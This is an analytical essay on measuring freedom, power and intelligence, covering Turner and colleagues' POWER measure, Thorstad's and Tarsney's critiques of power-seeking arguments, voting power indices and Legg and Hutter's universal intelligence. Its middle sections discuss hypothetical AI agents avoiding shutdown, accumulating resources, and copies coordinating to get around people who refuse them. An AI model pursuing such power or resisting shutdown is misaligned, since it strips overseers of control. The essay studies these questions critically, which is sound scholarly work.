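Counting options also requires deciding when two options are different. If each shade counts separately, a shop that sells forty shades of white paint has more colours than one that sells red, blue and green. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore decide which shop offers more freedom.

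The political philosopher Ian Carter defended a value-neutral measure of freedom. He argued that freedom has non-specific value, meaning value beyond that of the particular things a person is free to do. If we weight every option by its worth, calling someone freer only means that she has better options, and freedom itself adds nothing. Braham supports Carter by citing Berlin's remark that a man struggling against his chains need not know how he will use his freedom. Braham thinks power may have non-specific value too. For instance, people who design voting rules share out votes without knowing what the committee will vote on or whether its members want the power.

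Carter gives a good reason to want a neutral measure, but Berlin's example of the prisoner doesn't show that a complete one is possible. Once unchained, the man can stay where he was or walk away. His new options include all his old ones, so he is freer by set inclusion alone. The difficult cases are those where someone gains some options and loses others.

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) sorts the ways of ranking menus by how many preferences they use. With no preferences, we count options. With one, we compare the best option on each menu by that preference. With several, we can rank one menu above another when all the preferences agree. But if we require every possible preference to agree, we are back to set inclusion, since any option missing from a menu could be somebody's favourite.

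### POWER, step by step

Another way to use many preferences is to average over them, as Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did with a measure called POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether highly intelligent AI agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, but their definition could apply to any agent that fits the model.

In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states. Its action in each state determines either the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number, which is higher for states that serve the goal better. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so a reward t steps away is worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

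The optimal value of a state s for a goal R, written V*(s), is the largest discounted total of rewards that an agent starting in s can collect. This tells us how good a position s is for pursuing R. To cover many goals, Turner and colleagues take a probability distribution over reward functions and average the optimal values. They also make two corrections. They subtract R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can't affect that. They then multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which turns the total into an average per step and stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula is:

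POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a dead-end state stays there forever and collects the same reward r at every step, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r. The average of r is 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

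Now take a state in which the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there. It chooses whichever has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so this state has a POWER of 2/3. If the agent can stay for good in any of n states, each at most one step away, POWER is n/(n + 1). Nine options give 0.9, and a tenth adds less than 0.01 because it is rarely the best.

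POWER also depends on how well the agent can use an option. In one state in Turner and colleagues' example, the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave again at once. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only at every other step. With γ at 0.9, the first state has a POWER of about 0.59, between the dead end and the state with two lasting options. Counting options would give it the same score as the latter.

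The dead end scores 1/2, which is surprising for a measure of power because an agent there controls nothing. The score comes entirely from what Barry would call luck, since some goals happen to be well served by staying put. Being able to choose between two lasting options raises the score by only 1/6. Measuring control alone would require subtracting what the agent would have got without choosing.

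These scores also depend on the distribution of goals. If the agent is certain to have a single goal, with a reward of 1 in the dead end and 0 everywhere else, the dead end has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. The state with two lasting options has a POWER of 0, because the agent can't get from there to the dead end. The dead end scores higher than that state whenever the agent has this goal with a probability of more than one in seven and otherwise has random rewards as before.

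### What "most" goals means

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and they avoid relying on any one distribution by comparing each with its permutations, in which the same rewards go to different states. For example, if the goal is to be in the dead end, its permutations are the goals of being in each of the other states.

One state has more POWER than another for "most" distributions if, whichever distribution we start from, at least as many of its permutations give the first state strictly more POWER as give it strictly less.

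The example environment has eight states, so there are eight goals of the form "be in this state". The dead end is better for one goal, being in the dead end. The state with two lasting options is better for two, being in that state and being in its neighbour. The agent can't reach the other five states from either place, so the goals that reward them produce ties. The state with two options is therefore better for "most" goals only in the sense that it is better for two of the eight, while the dead end is better for one.

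Turner and colleagues prove that a state wins or ties every such vote if its possible futures include a copy of the other state's, meaning the same pattern with different states in it. Whenever a distribution favours the state with fewer futures, swapping the matching rewards produces another that favours the state with more, so the state with fewer can't win. The theorem ranks more pairs than set inclusion does. For example, it covers the dead end, which isn't one of the two lasting options, because staying in the dead end follows the same pattern as staying in either of them.

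But the result doesn't rank two states when neither state's futures include a copy of the other's. Counting each permutation once is also a choice to weight them equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some permutations may be more likely in practice, since people who design AI systems usually try to specify a good reward function.

A state with a higher average can still be worse for most goals. Suppose one state gives 0.5 for each of ten goals, while another gives 1 for four of them and 0.4 for the other six. The second state has the higher average, 0.64, but six goals do better in the first. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where, for a similar reason, seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

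### Does power help whatever the goal?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much such theorems support the argument that AI agents would seek power and disempower humanity. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that some things improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The third is that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses power.

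Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad replies that this needs a separate argument, since the theorems are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent that thinks shutdown is best could seek power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, by shutting itself down.

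He also asks why a particular agent's behaviour should depend on what most permutations of its goal would favour. An agent acts on the goals it has, not on the goals it would have had if its rewards had been shuffled. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. The permutations are evidence about behaviour only if the agent could easily have ended up with a shuffled goal.

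This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't undermine POWER as a description of what an agent could do. Another of Thorstad's examples is more damaging to the measure itself. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its possible futures include copies of the futures available in the ordinary rooms outside, so entering it tends to be optimal by the same reasoning that made agents avoid shutdown.

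Suppose Dreamland has a hundred states and the agent can stay in any of them. With independent random rewards, an agent inside has a POWER of 100/101, or about 0.99. If we instead treat the states as so alike that every goal must reward them equally, the score falls to 1/2, the same as for a dead end. This is the same problem as with the forty white paints. We can avoid the inflated score by saying which states are similar, but then we are judging what agents are likely to care about.

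### Ranking the chances an actor could bring about

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney compares situations by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, and asks what an agent with random goals would choose. He assumes very little about these goals, namely that they don't favour any outcome in advance, that no pattern of goals is impossible, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which means choosing the lottery with the best average result by its own goals.

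He considers four ways in which situation A can give more power than situation B and works out what each implies about the choice between A and B.

| A gives more power than B if | What an agent with random goals will do |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and some others | Choose A more often than B |
| A offers every lottery that B does, with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost certainly choose A |
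| A meets the first condition after we relabel the outcomes in B | Choose A at least as often as B |
| A meets the second condition after we relabel the outcomes in B | Choose A more often than B |

The top row covers several things that people call useful for almost any goal. A dead agent has only one lottery, and it could have got roughly the same one by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, since an agent can always ignore it. Money may meet the condition in the second row if it helps with every possible goal, though Tarsney says this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

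The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had complained that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial, because they define power as an ability to achieve one's ends without sacrificing anything. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, but they imply that agents will sometimes make sacrifices to become more powerful. If A improves on B in every direction, any agent that cares about anything will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the chance of being in A.

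Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the four conditions may all fail to apply. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking can fill the gaps and still match what agents with random goals tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence over a lottery. We can illustrate these with an office that picks one of ten candidates by drawing tickets. A veto lets its holder remove one candidate, so each of the others has a 1/9 chance. A nomination lets its holder give one candidate three tickets while the others have one each, so the nominee has a 3/12 chance.

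Whether the veto or the nomination gives an actor more power depends on how many candidates would satisfy her. If she would be happy with any candidate except one, the veto guarantees that she is satisfied, while the nomination gives her an 11/12 chance. If only one candidate would satisfy her, the nomination gives her a 1/4 chance and the veto only 1/9. Neither kind of influence favours any particular candidate, so insisting on neutrality between candidates can't settle which gives more power. We need to know whether actors tend to be easy or hard to please.

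We can always get an answer by averaging over what the actor might want. If her liking for each candidate is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the nomination gives her about 0.57 on average and the veto about 0.55. But this ranking only reflects the assumption about how likings vary. An average over people who dislike just one candidate would favour the veto.

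Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may not predict much about how agents will behave. It predicts more when agents have a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no situation is better for any goal. It predicts much less in a world of many competing actors, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet private life.

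### Can a voting index ignore preferences?

Political scientists have had a similar dispute about voting. A classical power index measures how often a member is decisive across the coalitions that could form. A member is decisive if the coalition would win with it and lose without it. Suppose a federal government needs the approval of at least one of two provinces to pass a law. There are four possible coalitions that include the government, and it is decisive in three of them. Each province also belongs to four, but is decisive only in the one it forms with the government alone. The Banzhaf index therefore gives the government 3/4 and each province 1/4.

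Critics objected that this ignores how the members would bargain. If the government can make a province a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a tiny share of the benefits, a province that cares only about its share will accept, because refusing would bring it nothing. On this view, the ability to refuse gives a province almost no power. Several researchers therefore developed indices that include the players' preferences.

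Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that preference-based indices confuse being unable to do something with not wanting to. They imagine Robinson Crusoe on his island with a laptop and a DVD of a Wagner opera. He can't stand Wagner and will never play the DVD, but he is able to. In the same way, the United States Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if the president never vetoes anything. They conclude that if power is an ability to affect an outcome, a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's own preferences about affecting it. They set aside the question of other people's preferences.

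In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) argued that an actor's power can't easily be separated from what the actor wants, because other people respond to what they think the actor wants. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What his oil money could buy depended on what other governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. When he changed his aims, the American government's response changed what he could do.

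Braham and Holler would remove an action from a person's options if a phobia made it psychologically impossible, but not if the person merely hated it. Napel and Widgrén also questioned this distinction, because strong dislike shades into phobia. Someone who always takes the stairs might be terrified of lifts or might just want the exercise, and there is no obvious point at which taking the lift stops being an option.

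The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Napel and Widgrén accept that power concerns possible outcomes, not the utility someone gets from them, and that we can measure power in a given situation without using preferences. Gaddafi's case shows that an actor's aims can affect which options it has, but not that we need to know how much the actor values those options to say what they are. Braham and Holler seem right about how to describe a given set of options, but, as Napel and Widgrén argue, we may need to know people's preferences to find out what the set contains.

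But an index also has to combine many situations into one number. Napel and Widgrén would give more weight to situations that are likely to arise and none to those that strategic players would never reach. The Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight, even if its members would refuse to work together. *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999) makes a related criticism of research on the European Union, arguing that the indices treat the possible states of the world as equally likely, so their conclusions depend heavily on how researchers divide the world into states.

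### Choosing the weights

Only set inclusion avoids these choices, but it cannot rank most pairs of positions. We can rank more pairs by relabelling outcomes, if we are willing to treat the outcomes as interchangeable. To rank every pair by how useful the positions are, someone has to decide how much each goal or situation counts. This is true even with equal weights, because the ranking then depends on what that person lists as a separate option, state or coalition.

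The formula for POWER shows how aim-neutral and plan-relative power are connected. If we put all the weight on the goal an actor actually has, POWER measures how well placed the actor is to achieve it, which is close to what Aird and Shovelain want to know. If we spread the weight over many goals, the actor's own goal hardly affects the result. The defence minister worried about the colonel would choose something in between, giving weight only to the colonel's plausible plans.

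The right weights therefore depend on why we are measuring power. People writing a constitution don't know who will hold office in fifty years, so they have good reason to consider a wide range of aims, including ones that nobody in politics has today. A funder who knows an applicant well would ignore useful information by doing the same.

Someone unsure of the weights can try several and see whether the ranking changes. In the earlier example, the state with two lasting options ranks above the dead end unless there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the actor specifically wants the dead end, so most people could agree on that ranking without agreeing on exact weights. The ranking of the veto and the nomination is much less stable, so anyone who calls one more powerful should say what kind of actor they have in mind.

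## Can intelligence be defined without building in a goal?

Aird and Shovelain's definition of intelligence depends on the actor's values. Some AI researchers have looked for a measure that applies to any agent, whatever it wants. The best known comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) identifies features common to many earlier definitions, such as success at some goal and the ability to adapt to different goals and surroundings. From these, Legg and Hutter derived their own definition, in which intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments.

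Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total can't exceed 1.
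- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.

In one of their environments, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. The agent's score, Υ, adds up its results in this game and in every other environment that a computer could simulate.

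There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves the weight for each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 15 bits has a weight of 1/32,768. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played superbly but did nothing else, therefore gets a very low score. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can pick up simple patterns in many environments.

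Legg and Hutter justify the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so the formula is a definition and not a test that anyone could run exactly.

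### What belongs to the agent

Aird and Shovelain say in a footnote that their use of "intelligence" fits Legg and Hutter's definition fairly well. They object that the definition, read literally, also covers wealth and physical strength. A billionaire can achieve more goals in more places than an equally clever person with no money. Aird and Shovelain count the billionaire's extra means as power.

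The formula separates intelligence from resources better than the sentence does. An agent in the formula is only a rule for choosing actions, and the environment determines what each action achieves, so money and muscles belong to the environment. Two people who would make the same choices in every possible situation get the same score, even if one of them is rich.

But this draws the boundary between intelligence and power in a different place from Aird and Shovelain's. Finding the right words to win over a crowd involves choosing actions, so it raises an agent's score, whereas Aird and Shovelain list persuasive ability under power. Legg and Hutter's score also doesn't depend on how the agent arrives at its choices. A machine that looked up every move in an impossibly large table of stored answers would score as well as one that worked the moves out.

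### Skilled at the wrong thing

To measure how well an agent achieves goals, we have to know which goals it is supposed to achieve. Legg and Hutter wanted to set an agent any task, but couldn't assume that it would understand instructions. They borrowed a solution from animal training, where a trainer can't explain a trick to a dog but can give it food for doing the right thing. Each environment sends the agent rewards. The task can be anything from chess to climbing a playground slide, but the agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible.

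This works badly for an agent with a different goal. Jessica Taylor gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It would be silly to call it unintelligent because it makes few staples.

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allowed rewards to be negative and gave each agent a twin that treats every reward as a punishment and every punishment as a reward. Suppose a machine has two levers, one with a reward of 0.01 and the other with a reward of −0.01, and an agent has a hundred pulls. It tries each lever once, then pulls the good one 98 times and ends with 0.98. Its twin learns just as fast and is just as consistent, but after trying each lever once it pulls the bad one 98 times and ends with −0.98.

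They proved that if every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, in which all rewards change sign, the twin's overall score is the negative of the original agent's. Aird and Shovelain would consider the two equally intelligent actors with opposite values.

Alexander and Hutter consider ignoring the minus sign on a negative score. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know the answers about as well as someone who gets them all right, and may have failed on purpose. Alexander and Hutter conclude that the signed score and its absolute value are equally valid measures, the first of performance and the second of an ability to push rewards consistently in one direction.

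Dropping the score's sign helps the twin but not the paperclip machine. In the same paper, they show that an agent whose actions don't depend on rewards scores exactly zero, because the rewards it gets in each environment cancel those it gets in the mirror image. A machine that made paperclips brilliantly but ignored rewards would therefore get the same score as one that pressed the same button forever.

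Legg and Hutter came close to accepting this point when they answered a different criticism. They agreed that a more accurate framework would separate the agent, the environment, and a goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They put the goal system inside the environment because this was simpler and enough for their purposes. If the goal system were separate, we could at least ask how well the paperclip machine does when it is rewarded for making paperclips. We would then have to find out each agent's goal before scoring it, as Aird and Shovelain's definition requires.

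### Which environments count as simple

The weights also depend on someone's choice, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In the theory, a "universal Turing machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, serves as the language. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice of machine makes little difference. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, enough to translate from one language to the other, and that number is small for reasonable machines.

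Even a few extra bits can matter a lot, because each one halves an environment's weight. Ten of them divide it by 1,024.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how badly the choice of machine can distort an agent's score. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when the same machine sets both its expectations and the weights in the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. We can describe an environment in which an agent that goes left first never gets any reward and any other agent always gets the maximum. We can then choose a machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight. With those weights, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that doesn't start by going left scores at least 0.99.

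We can also keep the measure fixed and give AIXI strange expectations. Leike and Hutter describe a version that is almost certain it will never receive any reward again if it departs from a fixed routine. It follows the routine as long as this yields a little reward, so it never discovers that it was wrong, and its score can be close to the lowest possible. With a suitable choice of machine, almost any behaviour can score near the top, including doing nothing.

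Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but they know of no accepted account of what makes a machine natural. The objection that nobody would choose such peculiar machines therefore doesn't give us a rule for excluding them. We could require that programs for the chosen machine be easy to translate into programs for a standard machine, but then we'd have to choose the standard machine.

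Hutter helped devise the measure and co-wrote both papers that expose these problems. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this could be useful, since someone who wanted to measure chess ability could pick a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs. I think both are right, and the chess example makes the problem clear, because whoever chooses the weights to measure chess skill has also chosen what the agent should be good at. Turner and colleagues made the same kind of choice when they averaged over goals to measure power.

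*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor may be good advice for choosing between explanations, but it is less clear why doing well in a simple world should count for so much more than doing well in a complicated one, especially if the agent will live in the complicated one.

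### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

Patel once told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point in his essay of 16 May 2026 and wrote that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived by that definition.

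Patel says he had accidentally defined intelligence as power, though he doesn't deny that such leaders are clever. If we instead define intelligence as skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, since physicists don't run the world. He suspects that extreme power may be less closely related to this skill than to height. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Trump is powerful because his government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate.

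The argument works against the sentence Patel started from, but less well against Legg and Hutter's formula, in which Stalin's police and army are part of his environment. To score him, we'd have to imagine how someone who makes choices the way he did would fare in many situations, including as a clerk or shopkeeper with no police. We can't infer much from his record as a dictator about how effective he would have been as a clerk.

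His rise to power is better evidence, since he began without the police and the army. But it is one success in one environment, and many people were competing for the same position. Legg and Hutter give an example of how misleading a single result can be. A man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says yes without hesitation, and the man shoots him. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

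One reader who replied to Patel asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. The most powerful people may not be the cleverest, because power also takes charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk. But intelligence could still strongly influence who gains power. Nearly everyone who gets close to the top may already have plenty of it, so the other traits would decide who wins among them.

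Aird and Shovelain's definition only partly escapes Patel's argument. They count only intellectual abilities and empirical beliefs as intelligence, so Stalin's army adds to his power but not to his intelligence. However, a person's beliefs can also depend on his office. A dictator with thousands of informers knows which generals are plotting against him, and that knowledge helps him make plans that serve his values. By Aird and Shovelain's definition it makes him more intelligent, even though he has it because of his office. If he lost the office, the reports would stop, and within a year or two he would know much less than his successor.

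Aird and Shovelain's list of intellectual abilities also includes the ability to coordinate with others, which Patel treats as the main source of power. They would therefore count some of what he calls power as intelligence, though not the authority that comes with a job. Under their distinction, Stalin's power doesn't automatically make him the most intelligent actor. But we can't use it to measure his mind separately from his position, because an actor's position affects what it knows.

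### Many copies of one mind

Patel was mainly interested in what to expect from AI. He argued that if power comes from cooperation, we should picture automated firms outcompeting everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI outthinking everyone.

Some readers accepted his account of power and thought it made AI more worrying. A person needs other people, who have their own aims and may not trust him. An AI system can copy itself and pass its memories to the copies, so one reader said that a single AI is already a collective. Another imagined thousands of copies, each far more capable than a person, that differed only in what they had worked on most recently. Each copy could have talents that human groups have to combine from different people, such as a physicist's understanding of nature and a politician's understanding of people.

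This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence matters little without cooperation, since copies might cooperate far more easily than people do. But it doesn't show that the copies would have authority, so Patel's point about legitimacy still holds to that extent. Ten thousand copies that agree about everything still can't sign a contract or enter a power station unless someone lets them or they find a way around the people who refuse.

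Copies also make it harder to separate intelligence from resources. The number of copies an AI can run depends on its computing power, which costs money. Aird and Shovelain noted that a grant-maker can in effect buy intelligence by hiring analysts. An AI that could rent more computers could do the same within hours by running more copies of itself.

### Measuring intelligence by what most goals require

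Taylor's own proposal was to look at what agents would need for almost any goal, rather than score them on a particular one. For example, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would need energy, and so would one with the goal of making as many staples as possible. Both would have reason to find better ways to get it. People who write about AI call such things convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would all pursue them as means. Taylor suggested that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these instrumental goals.

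The paperclip and staple machines could then count as equally intelligent. Taylor said "tends to" so that an agent that chose well but had bad luck would not be rated less intelligent. Legg and Hutter average over many environments for the same reason.

She called the definition rough and pointed out several difficulties with it. The definition may depend on thinking of agents as maximising expected utility, and it isn't obvious what a mouse's final goal is, or whether it has one. Some goals also lower an agent's score, since an agent that cares only about the next few minutes won't build a power station, and one that wants to die as quickly as possible will gather nothing.

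Other goals might raise the score by accident. Taylor imagined agents that believe in Newton's physics and want to arrange matter in certain patterns, not knowing that the patterns are working quantum computers. These agents would end up with enormous computing power because they happened to like those patterns.

So the definition is neutral between making paperclips and making staples, but not between all goals. A hermit who skillfully arranges the quiet mountain life he wants gets a low score because he has no use for more energy or money. Stalin would get a very high score because he gathered an extraordinary amount of both. This is the result that Patel found absurd, and it recurs even though the definition was meant to be free of any particular goal.

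One commenter objected that Taylor's definition of intelligence assumes that intelligent agents gather resources, which may usually be true but should be proved. The commenter argued that gathering resources makes sense only in games with several turns, whereas an agent can show intelligence in a game with one. For example, someone answering a hard mathematics question has no later turn to save anything for. Taylor replied that games with several turns matter more, since inventing a new technology takes many steps, and are a better setting for thinking about intelligent agents.

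She may be right about which games matter, but the definition also affects the disagreement between Thorstad and Tarsney about how far capable agents with various goals would seek power. If we define intelligence as a tendency to gather the means to most ends, part of the answer is true by definition, and we have learned nothing about what a clever machine would do. So the objection seems right. Gathering resources may be useful evidence of intelligence in an agent whose goals require them, but it shouldn't be part of the definition.

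Another commenter preferred to define intelligence by the range of goals an agent could successfully pursue. Taylor asked whether a paperclip machine can pursue a world without paperclips. The whole machine can't, because that conflicts with its goal. But if we could replace the part that contains the goal, the rest might be able to pursue almost anything. This would separate skill from aims quite cleanly in a machine built that way. It would be much harder with a person, and we'd still have to decide which goals to try and how much each should count.

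### When one source of information is better for everyone

We can sometimes compare one ingredient of intelligence, information, without using weights. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another to everybody, whatever they want and believed beforehand, exactly when the second source is a garbled version of the first. Garbling means scrambling the first source's reports at random, without looking at the truth again.

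Suppose a village well is equally likely to be clean or contaminated. Test A gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whichever is true. To make test B, someone runs test A and then reverses the result with a probability of one in four. Test B is right if test A was right and nobody reversed the result, or if test A was wrong and somebody did. It therefore gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7).

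Anyone who has test A can produce test B by flipping two coins and reversing A's result if both land heads. So whatever a person could achieve with B, she could also achieve with A by producing B this way and following the same plan. The harder half of the theorem is that if one source is not a garbled version of another, it is more useful than the other for at least one decision.

Test C illustrates the harder case, where neither test is a garbled version of the other. C always raises the alarm when the well is contaminated, but it also does so for half of all clean wells. If C raises no alarm, the water is certainly clean. Scrambling test A's results could never give that certainty, so C isn't a garbled version of A. A isn't a garbled version of C either, because A's reports of contamination are right nine times in ten, while C's alarms are right only two times in three.

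Three people have to decide whether to use the well. A villager gains 1 from drinking clean water and loses 3 from drinking contaminated water. A mother deciding for her baby gains 1 or loses 20. A poisoner who plans to serve the water to a guest gains 1 if it is contaminated and loses 1 if it is clean. Anyone who leaves the well alone gets 0, and without a test none of them can expect to do better.

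| Person deciding | Expected gain with test A | With test B | With test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mother | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Poisoner | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Test A reports clean water in half of cases. The villager then drinks, and expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. In the other half she doesn't drink and gets 0, so her average is 0.3. With test B, a report of clean water is right only 70 per cent of the time, so drinking would give her an expected 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. She therefore doesn't drink whatever test B reports, which makes the test worthless to her.

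Nobody does better with B than with A, even though the villager and the poisoner want opposite things, so ranking A above B doesn't favor anyone's goal. This neutral ranking applies to part of what Aird and Shovelain count as intelligence, which includes having reliable beliefs. But it doesn't measure how much anyone gains. Replacing B with A is worth 0.3 to the villager, 0.2 to the poisoner and nothing to the mother, who won't risk the water on a test that is wrong one time in ten. Tests A and C have no neutral ranking, because the mother is better off with C and the other two with A.

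The theorem also assumes that each person decides alone and can ignore a report without penalty. If other people know what someone has learned and change their behaviour in response, better information can leave a whole group worse off.

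## Who gains when the actor shares the world with others?

Extra information and extra options can both leave people worse off once others respond to them.

### A true forecast that hurts both farmers

Two farmers have fields on opposite banks of a river. One of the fields will flood this summer, and both are equally likely to flood. The farmer whose field stays dry will harvest 100 sacks of grain, and the other will harvest nothing. Suppose each farmer's well-being is the square root of the number of sacks she ends up with, so each extra sack adds less than the one before.

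If they make no agreement, each farmer has an equal chance of a well-being of 10 or 0, so her expected well-being is 5. If they sign a contract to split whatever grows, each is sure of 50 sacks, for a well-being of about 7.1.

Now suppose that before the farmers can sign anything, the weather service will announce which field will flood. The farmer with the dry field will then have no reason to share, so one farmer will get everything and the other nothing. Each farmer's expected well-being falls from 7.1 to 5. Each would have given up as many as 25 of her 50 guaranteed sacks to stop the announcement, since 25 sacks for certain are also worth 5.

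The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971. The forecast is accurate and free, and it probably makes both farmers more intelligent in Aird and Shovelain's sense. The effect doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the farmer in danger would be willing to ignore the forecast but can't make her neighbour ignore it.

The forecast would have done no harm if the farmers had signed a binding contract the day before. It could even have helped if the farmer in danger had been able to save some of her crop by cutting it early. In this example, saving about 17 sacks would make up for the lost contract, and saving more would leave both farmers better off in expectation. So someone publishing information about risks should ask whether people can act on it, and whether they have already had a chance to insure each other.

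### The fisherman's overdraft

Extra options can also weaken a bargainer. Suppose the fisherman who once gave up on buying a boat has saved $7,000 and found a boat worth $10,000 to him. The owner would sell for anything above $6,000. She knows how much he can pay, and she makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

If the buyer has only his savings, the boat's owner asks for 7,000 dollars, because a higher price would lose the sale. He gains 3,000 dollars from the deal and she gains 1,000. If his bank also gives him a 2,000-dollar overdraft and the owner hears about it, she asks for 9,000. He would rather pay that than go without the boat, so he gains 1,000 and she gains 3,000. The overdraft has cost him 2,000 dollars, even though nobody forced him to use it.

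A funder who gave him 2,000 dollars outright wouldn't have helped him either. He would still have left with the boat and no money, and the owner would have ended up with the funder's money.

Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), writing that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations. The scientific background to the economics Nobel Prize (2005) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops. They can no longer retreat, so the enemy has less reason to hope that they will.

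The trick works only if the other side knows about the missing option. If the owner wrongly suspects that the fisherman has an overdraft, she asks for 9,000 dollars, he can't pay, and neither of them gains anything. Having less to spend can also be a disadvantage. If he had saved only 5,000 dollars, he would have needed the overdraft to buy the boat, and it would have raised his gain from nothing to 3,000.

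Set inclusion ranks the fisherman as more powerful with the overdraft than without it, because he can do everything he could do before and more. Measuring his power by his own plan gives a better answer, provided we predict how the owner will respond. The overdraft makes no difference if he plans only to get a boat, but if he plans to get one without going into debt, it makes the plan fail.

### Getting more or getting ahead

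Selling the boat creates a total gain of 4,000 dollars at any price between 6,000 and 10,000, so the overdraft only changed how the two of them divided that gain. The owner's extra 2,000 was a gain in relative position, meaning she did better because someone else did worse. A gain is shared if it leaves others better off too, or at least no worse off.

Hirshleifer also considered people who profit from information without producing anything. Suppose a merchant hears the flood forecast a day before everyone else and buys the safe field from its owner at the old price. He makes a large profit, but there are still only 100 sacks of grain, and his profit is the seller's loss. He might pay a great deal for forecasts like this even if they were worth nothing to the farmers as a group.

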